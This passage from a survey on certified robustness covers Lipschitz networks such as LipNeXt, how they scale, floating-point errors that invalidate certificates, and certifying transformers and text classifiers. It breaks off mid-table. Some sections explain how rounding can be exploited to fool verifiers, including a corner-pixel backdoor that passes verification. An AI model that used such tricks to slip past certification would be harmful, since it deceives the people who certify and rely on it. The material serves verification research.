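The optimizer keeps each weight matrix on the surface of orthogonal matrices by multiplying it at every step by exp(A), where A is a skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient. An exact matrix exponential at every step would be too slow. But large networks need small learning rates, around 0.001, so A is usually small and the first few terms of the series are nearly exact. With the size of A measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, the optimizer uses

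- I + A + A²/2 if the size is below 0.05
- the same plus A³/6 if it is from 0.05 to 0.25
- the same plus A³/6 and A⁴/24 if it is from 0.25 to 1
- the full exponential otherwise.

The shortened series leaves a small error. For a rotation by 0.03 radians, the first formula lengthens every vector by about one part in ten million. After 10,000 such steps, the matrix could stretch vectors by 0.1%. The optimizer therefore resets all the stretching factors to 1 after each pass through the training data by replacing every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

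LipNeXt also adapts Lookahead, which steadies training by moving the weights halfway back to an earlier position every few steps. Lookahead usually averages the old and new weights, but the average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal. Averaging "no rotation" with a quarter turn, for instance, gives a matrix that shortens every vector by 29%. LipNeXt instead adds up the matrices A since the earlier position and applies half the sum from there, which for a rotation means turning by half the angle. Without Lookahead, CRA on CIFAR-10 falls from 73.2% to 72.4%, and without the regular resets it falls to 72.3%.

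**Shifts instead of convolutions.** An image network has to combine information from neighbouring pixels. Many recent networks do this with convolutions that apply a separate small grid of weights to each channel, one of the maps of numbers that a layer computes across the picture. Hu and colleagues state a theorem that, when the picture wraps around at its edges, such a convolution preserves all distances only if its grid has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. The convolution then only shifts the channel and perhaps reverses its sign.

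A filter with three weights a, b and c, applied to a row of pixels, shows why. A single bright pixel produces the output a, b, c. A bright pixel two places along produces the same output, shifted to match, so the outputs overlap only where the first has c and the second has a. The two inputs are perpendicular as vectors, and a linear operation that preserves distances keeps them perpendicular, so c × a must be zero. If c is zero, the outputs for two neighbouring pixels overlap only where one has b and the other has a, so a × b must also be zero. Only one weight can then be nonzero, and it must be 1 or −1 to preserve length.

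The published proof uses a different argument, which has a gap. It concludes that only one weight is non-zero because the weights add up to 1 or −1 and their squares add up to 1, but the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 also meet both conditions. On a row of only three pixels, those weights also preserve distances. The theorem therefore requires the picture to be large enough compared with the grid, as it normally is. The theorem also doesn't apply to convolutions that mix channels, which can be orthogonal without being shifts, as the Cayley and BRONet layers show.

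LipNeXt therefore uses shifts. Each layer moves one sixteenth of the channels up by one pixel, another sixteenth down, another left and another right, and leaves the remaining three quarters in place. An orthogonal matrix mixes the channels before the shift and its inverse undoes the mixing afterwards, so that different combinations of channels move in different layers. A second orthogonal matrix follows, and then an activation that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Because the shifts wrap around the image and so hide where its edges are, each layer also adds a learned number for every position, which does not affect distances between inputs.

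CRA on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on the proportion of channels shifted. It falls from 73.2% with some channels shifted to 53.6% with none, because the network cannot relate one pixel to another. With every channel shifted, it is 67.4%, perhaps because the network loses information about position.

These changes make training much faster for a given size. On eight H100 graphics processors, a LipNeXt with one billion parameters takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, compared with 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million. Part of the speed comes from low-precision arithmetic, whose rounding errors could affect whether the Lipschitz bound holds.

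### What larger networks buy

To study the effect of model size, Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on 400 ImageNet classes and measured CRA at radius 1. They first kept the depth at 32 layers and varied the width (the number of channels).

| Width | Clean accuracy | CRA at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% |
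| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |

From 64 million to one billion parameters, each step roughly doubles the model's size and adds 1.6 to 2.0 points of CRA, with no sign of the gains shrinking. Extra depth helps less. At a width of 2,048, going from 16 to 32 layers adds 1.5 points and from 32 to 64 adds 0.7, while 128 layers do slightly worse than 64. When the total is fixed at one billion parameters, 32 layers work best.

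On all 1,000 classes, doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised CRA by 1.3 points at radius 1 and by 0.9 points at 36/255. If every further doubling added 1.3 points, reaching 50% at radius 1 would take about 21 doublings, or a network two million times larger. This projection is very rough because it relies on a single doubling, but it suggests that size alone will not make certified ImageNet models accurate.

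The comparison with BRONet supports the same conclusion. At 36/255, the largest LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of an 86-million-parameter BRONet that had generated images added to its training data. LipNeXt's lead might grow if it were also trained on generated ImageNet images.

On small data sets, larger networks can also overfit, learning the training pictures too closely and doing worse on new ones. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10 raised CRA at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2% but lowered it at the larger radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues report that further growth kept improving clean accuracy but lowered CRA. Training with generated images reversed the decline. The 256-million-parameter network then reached 54.9% at 108/255, and one twice as large reached 55.8%.

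### What more data buys

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) measured the effect of dataset size by training 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. They made more passes through the smaller subsets to keep computation equal across networks. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified robust accuracy (CRA) at radius 36/255. More computation on the same data helped much less.

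The best network in this setup had a CRA of about 62% with the full 50,000 training images. If CRA kept rising five points with each doubling of the training set, the network would need around 2.4 million images to reach 90%. Generated images have produced smaller gains. Adding four million of them raised LiResNet's CRA from 69.8% to 78.1%. This made the training set 81 times larger, a little over six doublings, so the average gain was only about 1.3 points per doubling.

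Generated images may be less useful for training than real ones. Prach and Lampert also found that the gains shrink if the network stays the same size while the data grow. Some flattening is inevitable as accuracy approaches 100%. Brau and colleagues, writing in October 2026, consider generated data effective but doubt that researchers can keep adding more of it indefinitely.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) had already reached a similar conclusion about uncertified robustness in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on adversarial examples with an ℓ∞ limit of eight brightness steps. They varied the network's size and the number and quality of generated images, then fitted a formula that predicts robustness from all three. Their best network, trained on 300 million generated images, kept 74% accuracy under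 a standard set of attacks. Brau and colleagues still gave that figure as the best result in 2026.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate at 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. The prediction assumes the training methods of 2024 and does not cover certified networks. Its threat model also allows much larger changes than the one in the table of certified results. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by eight steps produces a change of Euclidean size 1.74, about 12 times the table's limit of 36/255.

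### Why the gap persists

A certified radius is only a lower bound, so some uncertified pictures may be robust. But a better bound can raise CRA only by certifying pictures that the network already labels correctly. For the largest LipNeXt at 36/255, even a perfect verifier could add at most 15.8 points of CRA, and the network would still mislabel 43% of ImageNet pictures.

Results on training pictures also count against this explanation. Prach and Lampert trained a 1-Lipschitz network that certified almost all of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, even at radius 1. The same bound applies to test pictures, where the network did much worse. A loose bound might still reduce clean accuracy indirectly, because training would have to produce wider margins than robustness requires. Researchers could measure how loose the bound is by attacking the uncertified pictures at the same radius. If the attacks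 changed the network's label for nearly all of them, the bound would be close to exact.

**Limited capacity.** Lai and colleagues argue that a small Lipschitz constant leaves a network too simple to give every picture a large margin. They support this with a theorem that the average margin loss on the training set is, with high probability, at least

error rate on new data − 2 × complexity − a term that shrinks with more data

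where complexity measures how well the family of networks can fit random labels. The theorem does show that a simple network cannot do much better on its training pictures than on new ones. It doesn't show that either result must be poor, because the bound is also low when the error rate is low.

Prach and Lampert fitted the training pictures by training for 3,000 passes without the usual random crops and flips. This is strong evidence that capacity is not what limits certified networks on CIFAR-10 at its present size. It also qualifies their 2023 report that 1-Lipschitz networks have trouble fitting their training data. ImageNet may be different, since LipNeXt keeps improving there as it gets wider. Measuring CRA on the ImageNet training pictures would help to settle whether capacity is the limit there. A low figure would mean that the network cannot fit the data, and a figure far above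 the test result would mean that it fits the data but does not generalise.

If an allowed change can turn a picture of one class into a picture of another, no classifier can be both accurate and robust. This happens under some threat models. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled their best network. The researchers estimated that human accuracy would also level off at about 90% under such attacks, because roughly 10% of the altered pictures no longer fit their original labels.

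Overlap is a poor explanation for the certified results, though. A change of 36/255 is too small to turn a cat into a dog. Even at radius 1 on ImageNet, an attacker can change every value by only two thirds of a brightness step, or change a few values by much more. People could still recognise nearly all of these pictures, yet LipNeXt certifies only 22.4% of them.

Prach and Lampert trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture for either accuracy or robustness by changing a single number t in the loss, but no value of t gave good results on both. The loss divides the scores by their standard deviation plus t. At t = 0, shrinking all the scores together does not change the loss, so the loss does not penalize tiny margins. The network reached 93.2% clean accuracy and a certified robust accuracy (CRA) of 0%. At t = 0.1, small margins raise the loss, and the network reached 76.8% clean accuracy and a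 CRA of 61.7%.

This shows a real trade-off for a particular architecture and training set, but it is not fixed. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 18 points and CRA by 20 from Cayley to the best LipNeXt. People are both accurate and robust on such pictures, so it is possible for a classifier to be both.

**Too little data.** Prach and Lampert think a robust classifier exists but is much harder to learn, because it cannot use faint features. They use an artificial problem to prove that this is possible. Each input has several large features, each 1 or −1, and one tiny feature. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of large features, and the sign of the tiny feature always matches the label.

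An ordinary classifier can predict the label perfectly from the tiny feature. An attacker can set that feature to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn how the large features determine the label. With 1,000 training examples, the construction uses 16 large features, which have 65,536 possible combinations. The examples cover at most 1.5% of these combinations, and the classifier can only guess the label for the rest. Its robust accuracy is below 51% on average, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of large features.

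CIFAR-10 shares some of this structure. Prach and Lampert split the pictures into 3,072 independent patterns, ordered by how much the pictures vary along each. Removing the strongest 512 left only 2% of the variation. An ordinary network still labelled 85% of the test pictures correctly, while a 1-Lipschitz network had a CRA of 9%, no better than guessing. When they kept the 16 strongest patterns and the faintest but removed those in between, the ordinary network reached 86% and the 1-Lipschitz network 35%. So ordinary networks can rely on details that an attacker could erase with a very small change.

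The experiment shows that faint features are useful, but not that more data would make up for losing them. One could test this directly by collecting several million new, real photographs in the CIFAR-10 classes and training larger 1-Lipschitz networks on them. If clean accuracy and CRA both kept rising towards human levels, lack of data would be the main cause of the gap. If CRA levelled off well below that, even though the networks could fit all the new photographs, the cause would have to be the training methods or a trade-off that more data cannot remove.

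## Whether the proof holds for the program that is deployed

The certified accuracies of LipNeXt and other Lipschitz networks rest on a theorem about real numbers. Brau and colleagues define certifiability in terms of computation on the deployed model, but a deployed model is a program, and programs round. Most of them use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits: about seven in the float32 format, sixteen in float64 and three in float16. After every operation the computer rounds the result to the nearest number it can store, so the order of additions can change a sum. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, give an example in float64:

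(10²⁰ + 2020) − 10²⁰ = 0
(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 2020 = 2020

Near 10²⁰, neighbouring float64 numbers are 16,384 apart, so adding 2020 has no effect. In float64, (10²⁰ + 2020) − 10²⁰ therefore gives 0, while (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 2020 gives 2020. Each unit of a network may add up thousands of products, and different software libraries and processors add them in different orders. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic therefore describes a function that none of them computes exactly.

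### Three flaws in one certifier

The certifier is also a program, so it can contain ordinary bugs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, by Tobler, Syeda and Murray, describes three flaws in the published code for GloRo networks, which output ⊥ when they cannot certify a label.

The first flaw makes the code underestimate the Lipschitz constant. To estimate how far a layer can stretch a vector, the code applies the layer repeatedly and rescales the result to length 1 each time. It adds 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing, to avoid dividing by zero. If the layer's weights are very small, this addition is larger than the length, so the vector shrinks at every step and the estimate comes out too low. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the estimate was almost 6% below the true value.

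The error can be far larger. Tobler and colleagues took a handwritten-digit classifier with 98.45% accuracy and no robustness training, and rescaled its last two layers in opposite directions, which left its true sensitivity essentially unchanged. The GloRo code then reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. But the researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set. The true robust accuracy at that radius is therefore at most about 13%.

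The second flaw is in how the code handles ties. The code is meant to compute the score of ⊥ from every class except the winner, but it identifies the winner by score, so it also leaves out any class that ties with the winner. If all the classes tie, none remain, and the code certifies the answer at every radius. The true radius is zero, because such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues found inputs of this kind for three image classifiers.

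The third flaw comes from rounding alone. In a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the computed Lipschitz constant rounded to zero, and the code again certified everything at every radius.

An attacker can exploit the first or third flaw only by supplying the model, for example by posting one online and advertising it as robust. Exploiting the second requires only knowing the weights and controlling the input. When Tobler and colleagues trained GloRo networks honestly and certified them with a program free of these flaws, the figures hardly changed, so the flaws don't show that the published GloRo results were wrong.

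### Approaching a norm from above

Even without the bugs, the GloRo code could underestimate a layer's spectral norm, because it estimates the norm by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. Power iteration starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, where M is the layer's matrix. This turns v towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is the stretching factor for the current v, ‖Mv‖/‖v‖, which can't exceed the largest such factor, the spectral norm.

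For a matrix that stretches one direction by 1 and a perpendicular direction by 0.9, starting with v = (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.937, 0.947 and 0.958 as the first three estimates. The estimates keep rising towards 1, so a program that stops early will use a value that is too low. If v starts at right angles to the most-stretched direction, the estimate can settle on 0.9.

Small errors of this kind multiply across layers. Suppose each of 20 layers has a true norm of 1 and the program stops at an estimate of 0.95. The computed Lipschitz constant is 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, so every certified radius is 2.8 times too large. A picture with a valid radius of 0.24 would get a certificate for a radius of 0.67. Leino and colleagues run the method until the estimates stop changing, which greatly reduces the error, but their final figure is still an estimate from below rather than a proven upper bound.

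Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Each round replaces M with MᵀM, which squares every stretching factor. After n rounds, the method computes the Frobenius norm of the result and takes the square root n times. For the matrix with factors 1 and 0.9, the bound starts at 1.345 and falls to 1.134, 1.046 and 1.011 as the smaller factor matters less. Every one of these values is a valid upper bound. Stopping at 1.011 in all 20 layers would make the certified radius about 19% smaller than necessary, but the certificate would still be true.

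Tobler and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks that code meets its written specification, to build a certifier based on Gram iteration. The program calculates with exact fractions. When it rounds a number to keep the arithmetic manageable, it bounds the error and adds that bound back. It approximates square roots from above; for √2, its successive estimates are 2, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.414216.

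The program computes the network's Lipschitz bounds once, before certifying any answers. On a laptop this took 17 minutes for a digit classifier with eight hidden layers, 20 minutes for a clothing classifier (Fashion-MNIST) and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 classifier, whose inputs are about four times larger. Certifying each answer then takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network. CRA was 95.40% on digits at a radius of 0.3, 79.54% on clothing at 0.25 and 35.95% on CIFAR-10 at 0.141. These figures are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.22 percentage points below those from the unverified GloRo code, so proving the certifier correct reduced certified accuracy very little.

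However, it handles only fully connected ReLU networks with no added constants, and the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy was just 57.7%. The proof also assumes a few standard theorems of linear algebra. Most importantly, its specification describes a network that calculates with real numbers.

### What rounding does to a Lipschitz certificate

This last gap can invalidate certificates, even though a global Lipschitz constant usually exaggerates a network's sensitivity and so leaves some slack. Murray (2026) tested the Dafny certifier in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. For all three classifiers, he found pairs of inputs with different labels that were closer together than the radius certified for one of them. In float32, the format the networks were designed for, the certified radii in these pairs were far too small to matter in practice. With float16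 and bfloat16, another 16-bit format, he found failures at radii large enough to be meaningful.

Murray's remedy is to require a larger margin. Let L bound how fast the gap between two scores can change. The usual test requires the margin to exceed L·ε, where ε is the radius. The corrected test is

computed margin − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

where E₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the margin at the original picture, and E₂ bounds it at any other picture in the ball. Both are needed because the theorem compares two runs of the program, and each run rounds.

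To find these terms, the certifier follows the worst possible error through the network. At each layer, the error is at most the previous layer's error times an amplification factor close to the layer's norm, plus the new rounding error. If u is the largest relative error of one operation and n is the number of products in a sum, rounding can change the sum by as much as (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the total size of its terms. For the 784 pixels of a digit image, this multiplier is about 0.00005 in float32 and 0.47 in float16. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image in float16, it is more than 3. The certifier must also show that no intermediate result exceeds the largest number the format can hold.

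The corrected test rejected every counterexample that Murray had constructed. The table shows its cost for ordinary test images in float32.

| Data set | Radius | Certified, assuming exact arithmetic | Certified, allowing for rounding | Average extra margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 109% |

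These percentages include certified answers that are wrong, so they are not CRA. Dividing the extra margin by L gives a rough loss of radius. A typical digit image loses about 0.01, and a typical CIFAR-10 image loses about 0.15, which is more than the whole radius being tested. In float16 the correction was so large that Murray could not certify any test images.

The correction removed 27% of the original certificates on CIFAR-10, but these were not necessarily all false, because it assumes that all rounding errors push in the same harmful direction, and in practice many cancel. Murray made the correction less cautious by also running the network in float64 and measuring the error at the original picture, which replaces most of the bound in E₁. CRA on CIFAR-10 was then 25.6%, compared with 36.0% under exact arithmetic. The same measurement can't replace E₂, because nobody can run the network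 on every picture in the ball.

The proof checker Rocq has verified Murray's proofs, but they assume standard rounding and fully connected ReLU networks. They do not yet cover convolutions or the special-purpose arithmetic of many AI chips. LipNeXt would be a much harder case because it uses low-precision arithmetic in training and has far wider layers.

### Verifiers and the networks people give them

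Programs that verify finished networks have the same problem, and a complete verifier has no margin that could mask it. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested a complete verifier called MIPVerify on small classifiers for digits and CIFAR-10 images. They darkened test images until the verifier could only just prove robustness, then searched the permitted ball around each one for an image that the real program labelled differently.

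The experiment used 64 images and five ways of computing the same convolutions in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, giving 320 cases. The verifier's result was false in 82 of them. One fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82, so whether a "proved" statement was true depended on which routine the library used.

Looser bounds gave some protection. CROWN, the linear-bound method, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones, so it produced no false proofs for them. But when Jia and Rinard could design the network themselves, they got CROWN to produce a false proof as well.

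Zombori and colleagues showed that the problem gets much worse when an attacker designs the network. Their network contained a sum that came to 1 or 0 depending on the order of addition, and the rest of the network amplified the difference. MIPVerify missed the resulting change of label with all three optimisation programs they tried. They then used the same method to build a backdoor into a digit classifier, which could be activated by slightly brightening one corner pixel. The altered classifier passed verification exactly as the original had.

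A common suggestion is to verify a slightly larger radius than the certificate claims. This would probably cover ordinary float32 networks, whose rounding errors are small, but it doesn't prove that they are covered, and it doesn't help against a network designed to turn a rounding error into an arbitrary change in output. Zombori and colleagues could disable their own backdoor by slightly disturbing the weights, though they expect other attacks to exist. Their finding matters whenever a developer submits a model to an authority for certification, because the developer controls both the weights and how the deployed program runs.

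One of the two sound alternatives that Jia and Rinard discuss is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the verifier's range always includes the computed result. This works only if the verifier has a correct model of how the deployed program calculates. Murray notes that a few verifiers, such as ERAN, account for the network's rounding, but almost none of the tools in the annual verification competition do. He also reports that even verifiers that model floating-point arithmetic have given wrong answers about specially built networks when the order of operations or the mix of number formats differed from the model.

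The other option is to change the network so that rounding errors no longer affect the result. If all weights and intermediate values are multiples of fixed steps, and the accumulated error stays below half a step of the result, the program can round each result to its exact value. Every implementation then computes the values that the proof assumes.

### Testing the verifiers themselves

The verification competition penalises wrong answers heavily, but only when someone notices them. The organisers compare the tools' results, so they can detect a false proof when another tool finds a counterexample. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proofs for an entire set of vision transformer queries on which no other tool had found a counterexample. The claim later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

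Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, built a benchmark for catching verifiers that claim false proofs. They trained 26 networks to misclassify 206 chosen inputs while resisting attacks almost everywhere else. Ordinary attacks rarely find these planted counterexamples, so a verifier has to attempt a proof, and any proof it then claims must be false. The benchmark exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. It also includes queries without planted counterexamples, so that developers cannot simply assume that every query has one.

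A verifier that passes has avoided 206 known traps, which is useful evidence that it is sound but not a proof. Tobler and colleagues' approach gives stronger assurance where it is available, because they proved the final checking program correct. That program is short, whereas a modern verifier is large, optimised software that changes every year.

### Rounding in randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids most of these problems because its theorem applies to any base classifier, including one that rounds. The votes come from the deployed program, so the count already reflects any errors it makes. Problems with the noise added to the inputs can still undermine the guarantee.

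On a computer that keeps three significant digits, a pixel value of 0.5 plus noise of −0.551 gives −0.051. Noise values near −0.55 have three decimal places, so every noisy copy of this pixel near −0.05 also has three. A pixel value of 0 plus noise of −0.0512 gives −0.0512, which has four. In exact arithmetic, both pixels could produce any value near −0.05, and the smoothing proof depends on this overlap. With rounding, a base classifier that examined the last digits could tell the two pictures apart and change its vote completely, even if one lay within the other's certified radius.

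An ordinary trained network is unlikely to do this, but an untrusted supplier could build one that does. Storing pixel values and noise as whole-number multiples of a small step would make the addition exact, but the noise would no longer be exactly Gaussian, and the proof would have to allow for the difference. A simpler programming error is to reuse a fixed random seed. The certificate assumes that the attacker cannot predict the noise, but an attacker who knows the seed can predict it.

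### When the model changes after certification

Quantization stores a network's weights, and often its intermediate values, with fewer bits to save memory and time. The rounded weights define a new network. If the original had orthogonal layers, the new matrices will generally not be exactly orthogonal, so the certifier has to bound their norms again. Rounding intermediate values has no Lipschitz constant, because two nearly equal values on either side of a rounding threshold end up a whole step apart. The certifier then needs an error term like Murray's. A verifier has to prove the properties again for the quantized network, although integer arithmetic can make that proof exact. With smoothing, the operator only has to collect new votes from the quantized program.

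Fine-tuning, or training a finished network further on new data, changes the weights more deliberately. As after any retraining, a verifier has to prove the network's properties again. An orthogonal network keeps its bound of 1 unless someone adds an unconstrained correction to the weights, but its CRA has to be measured again. Whole-system certificates can be easier to renew. The drone's barrier certificate required only that the network's correction stay within 1 of the ideal one, so after fine-tuning, engineers would have to prove that condition again but could keep the rest of the certificate.

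A runtime monitor, a program that checks the system while it operates, is poor at detecting either change from the outputs, because a network with an outdated certificate still produces normal-looking scores. Comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the loaded weights and software with that of the certified version detects either change and takes almost no computing time.

**Altered preprocessing** can invalidate a certificate even if the weights stay the same. Many programs subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, this multiplies every distance by 4, so a radius of 0.24 measured after the step is 0.06 in the original picture. For a linear step like this, one can calculate the factor and include it in the Lipschitz constant L. Image compression involves rounding and needs separate treatment. Accuracy also has to be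 measured again, because the network receives different inputs. A monitor can easily catch a wrong image size, or pixel values that run from 0 to 255 when the network expects 0 to 1, but it may miss a subtler change such as a new resizing method.

**Inputs outside the operating domain** do not invalidate a Lipschitz certificate's bound, which holds for every input, but they do undermine the accuracy figures, which came from a test set, and any bound on the failure rate. How well a monitor can detect such inputs depends on how the specification describes the domain. For the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, a monitor can compare five numbers with the proved ranges and switch to a backup when one falls outside. Camera images have no comparable list of limits. A monitor can check the weather, the light level or the vehicle's speed, and estimate how unusual an image is compared with the training data,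 but that estimate may be wrong.

Auditing can reveal slower changes. If a system's certified failure rate is at most one in a thousand and auditors find ten failures in 2,000 randomly chosen cases, when at most about two would be expected, conditions have almost certainly changed. The certified condition would then have to be established again on a new sample. Auditing needs correct labels and takes time, so it can't prevent the first failures.

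### What would settle the question

For small networks in float32, Murray's results come close to an answer. The theorem can be made to cover standard rounding, and the correction makes little difference on the two easier data sets. The question remains open for large networks and low-precision arithmetic. A decisive test would take a network of LipNeXt's size, fix the number format, the software and the order of operations, and compute its CRA with a certifier proved sound for exactly that program. Outside testers would then search the running system for label changes within the certified radii. If CRA fell by only a few points and the testers found nothing, rounding would be an ordinary engineering problem. If almost every certificate disappeared, as happened in float16, the testers would next attack the uncertified pictures on the same system. Frequent successes would show that rounding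 makes such networks fragile. If the attacks mostly failed, researchers would need tighter error bounds, or networks that calculate in exact integer steps.

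## Whether language models and agents can be certified

Most of the certificates described so far cover image classifiers or controllers with a few inputs, but most people who use AI now use language models or agents built on them. These systems are harder to certify because researchers have not agreed on how to measure a small change to a text, harm is hard to define, and the models' attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

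Changing one pixel value by one brightness step practically never changes what a picture shows. Text has no equally harmless step. Replacing one letter turns "the drug is now safe" into "the drug is not safe", while a paraphrase with the same meaning may change every word. Researchers often measure changes to text by edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. A classifier certified against one edit would have to treat the two statements about the drug alike, and the certificate would not cover the paraphrase.

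Whether an answer is harmful depends on who receives it, so certificates for language models use a substitute for harm, such as a filter's classification or a list of forbidden replies. How useful a certificate is depends on how closely the substitute matches actual harm.

### Why attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. An attention layer replaces each token's list with a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights depend on scores, and each score is a product of numbers from two tokens. Transformers are hard to certify because both factors in this product change when the text changes.

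Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. A simplified layer shows why. Let each token be a single number, and let token i give token j a score of xᵢ·xⱼ and a weight proportional to e raised to that score. The output for token i is the weighted average of all the tokens. Suppose the tokens are 0, 100 and −100. The first token's scores are all zero, so its weights are equal and its output is 0. If the first token changes to 0.01, its scores with the other two become 1 and −1, the weights shift towards 100, and the output rises to about 57.5, which is 5,750 times the change in the input. If the other tokens are 1,000 and −1,000, a change of 0.001 is magnified 575,000 times. The factor grows with the square of the spread between tokens, so it has no upper bound across all inputs.

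Attention has a finite constant if its inputs are bounded, and transformers normally bound them by rescaling the numbers before each attention layer. But the constant may be large. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) notes that it grows with the square root of the text's length, so a text 100 times as long has a constant about ten times as large. The rescaling step can also greatly amplify small changes, because it divides by the spread of a token's numbers, which may be close to zero.

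Kim and colleagues proposed a different attention layer that scores two tokens by the squared distance between them. Its Lipschitz constant is finite however large the input values are, provided that both tokens pass through the same weight matrix. Their Euclidean bound still grows with the number of tokens. Excluding the contribution of the weights, it is about 17 for 10 tokens and 590 for 1,000. A later design, LipsFormer, replaces every transformer component whose output can change sharply when its input changes slightly. However, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, point out that LipsFormer's official code omits the small constant that prevents division by zero, which may make a bound impossible.

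Newhouse and colleagues limited the weights throughout training and measured how much accuracy this lost. A transformer with two million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 correctly predicted 60% of the tokens in Shakespeare's text. On internet text, a model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. To match the unconstrained model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. With that bound, even a margin of 10 would certify a radius below 10⁻²⁶³, far smaller than any positive number that float32 can store.

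That bound is probably extremely loose. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the constrained model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained one. A better method might therefore prove a much tighter bound for the same model. But Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt avoids attention because attention's sensitivity is hard to control.

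### Certifying one attention head

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, studies a smaller unit, the attention head, which is one of several parallel attention calculations in a layer. The specification limits how far the head's output can move in a chosen direction when its input vectors change slightly. Ataei proves that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens, if every coordinate can vary within a range. The problem is hard because both tokens vary and are multiplied together. If the token whose output is being computed stays fixed, the exact worst case can be found in polynomial time. The same is true if each token can change only to alternatives on a given list, so certification can be easier because text is discrete.

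For the general case, Ataei derives an upper bound whose error shrinks with the square of the size of the change. He tested it on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using five short prompts. When each token's vector could move by 1% of its length, the new bound typically overestimated the worst case by about 10% of the output's actual range of movement. CROWN, the linear-bound method, overestimated it by 217%.

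The calculation took a median of 22 seconds per head with five tokens in view and over six minutes with thirteen. It also covers only changes to the vectors that one head reads, but a real change to a prompt passes through many heads and layers. When Ataei followed small changes through a whole block of GPT-2, linear bounds overestimated their nonlinear effects by a factor of roughly 100. A certificate for the whole model would have to control that error across twelve blocks, and current models are much larger.

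### Certificates for one or two edits

Simpler text classifiers already have deterministic certificates. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, adapted the Lipschitz method to a small convolutional network that reads text one character at a time. If one edit can change the gap between two class scores by at most G, the certified number of edits is

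gap ÷ G, rounded down

and the certificate uses the smallest result over all rival classes.

To find G, Abad Rocamora and colleagues follow one edit through the network. The edit adds, removes or replaces one character's vector, which limits the size of the initial change. The convolution reads windows of ten characters, so the change affects at most ten windows, and the sizes of the ten corresponding weight matrices limit the total effect. The network then adds up the results from all the windows regardless of position, so it does not matter that an insertion moves the rest of the text along by one place. Multiplying the limits for each step gives G. During training, the researchers divide each layer by its own limit so that G is at most 1.

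Suppose such a classifier labels "Shares fall after weak earnings report" as business news, with a gap of 2.3 to the next class. If G is 1, no two edits can change the label, including the two that produce "Share fall after weak earnings retort". A gap of 1.7 would certify the label against one edit, and a gap of 0.9 would not certify it against any.

The table shows results for four data sets: news topics (AG-News), film-review sentences (SST-2), fake-news detection and full film reviews (IMDB). The exhaustive check runs the classifier on every text one edit away. Checking every text two edits away would take too long, so for two edits the table gives the accuracy under an attack, which is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

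| Data set | Clean accuracy | One edit: exhaustive check | One edit: certified | Two edits: accuracy under attack | Two edits: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
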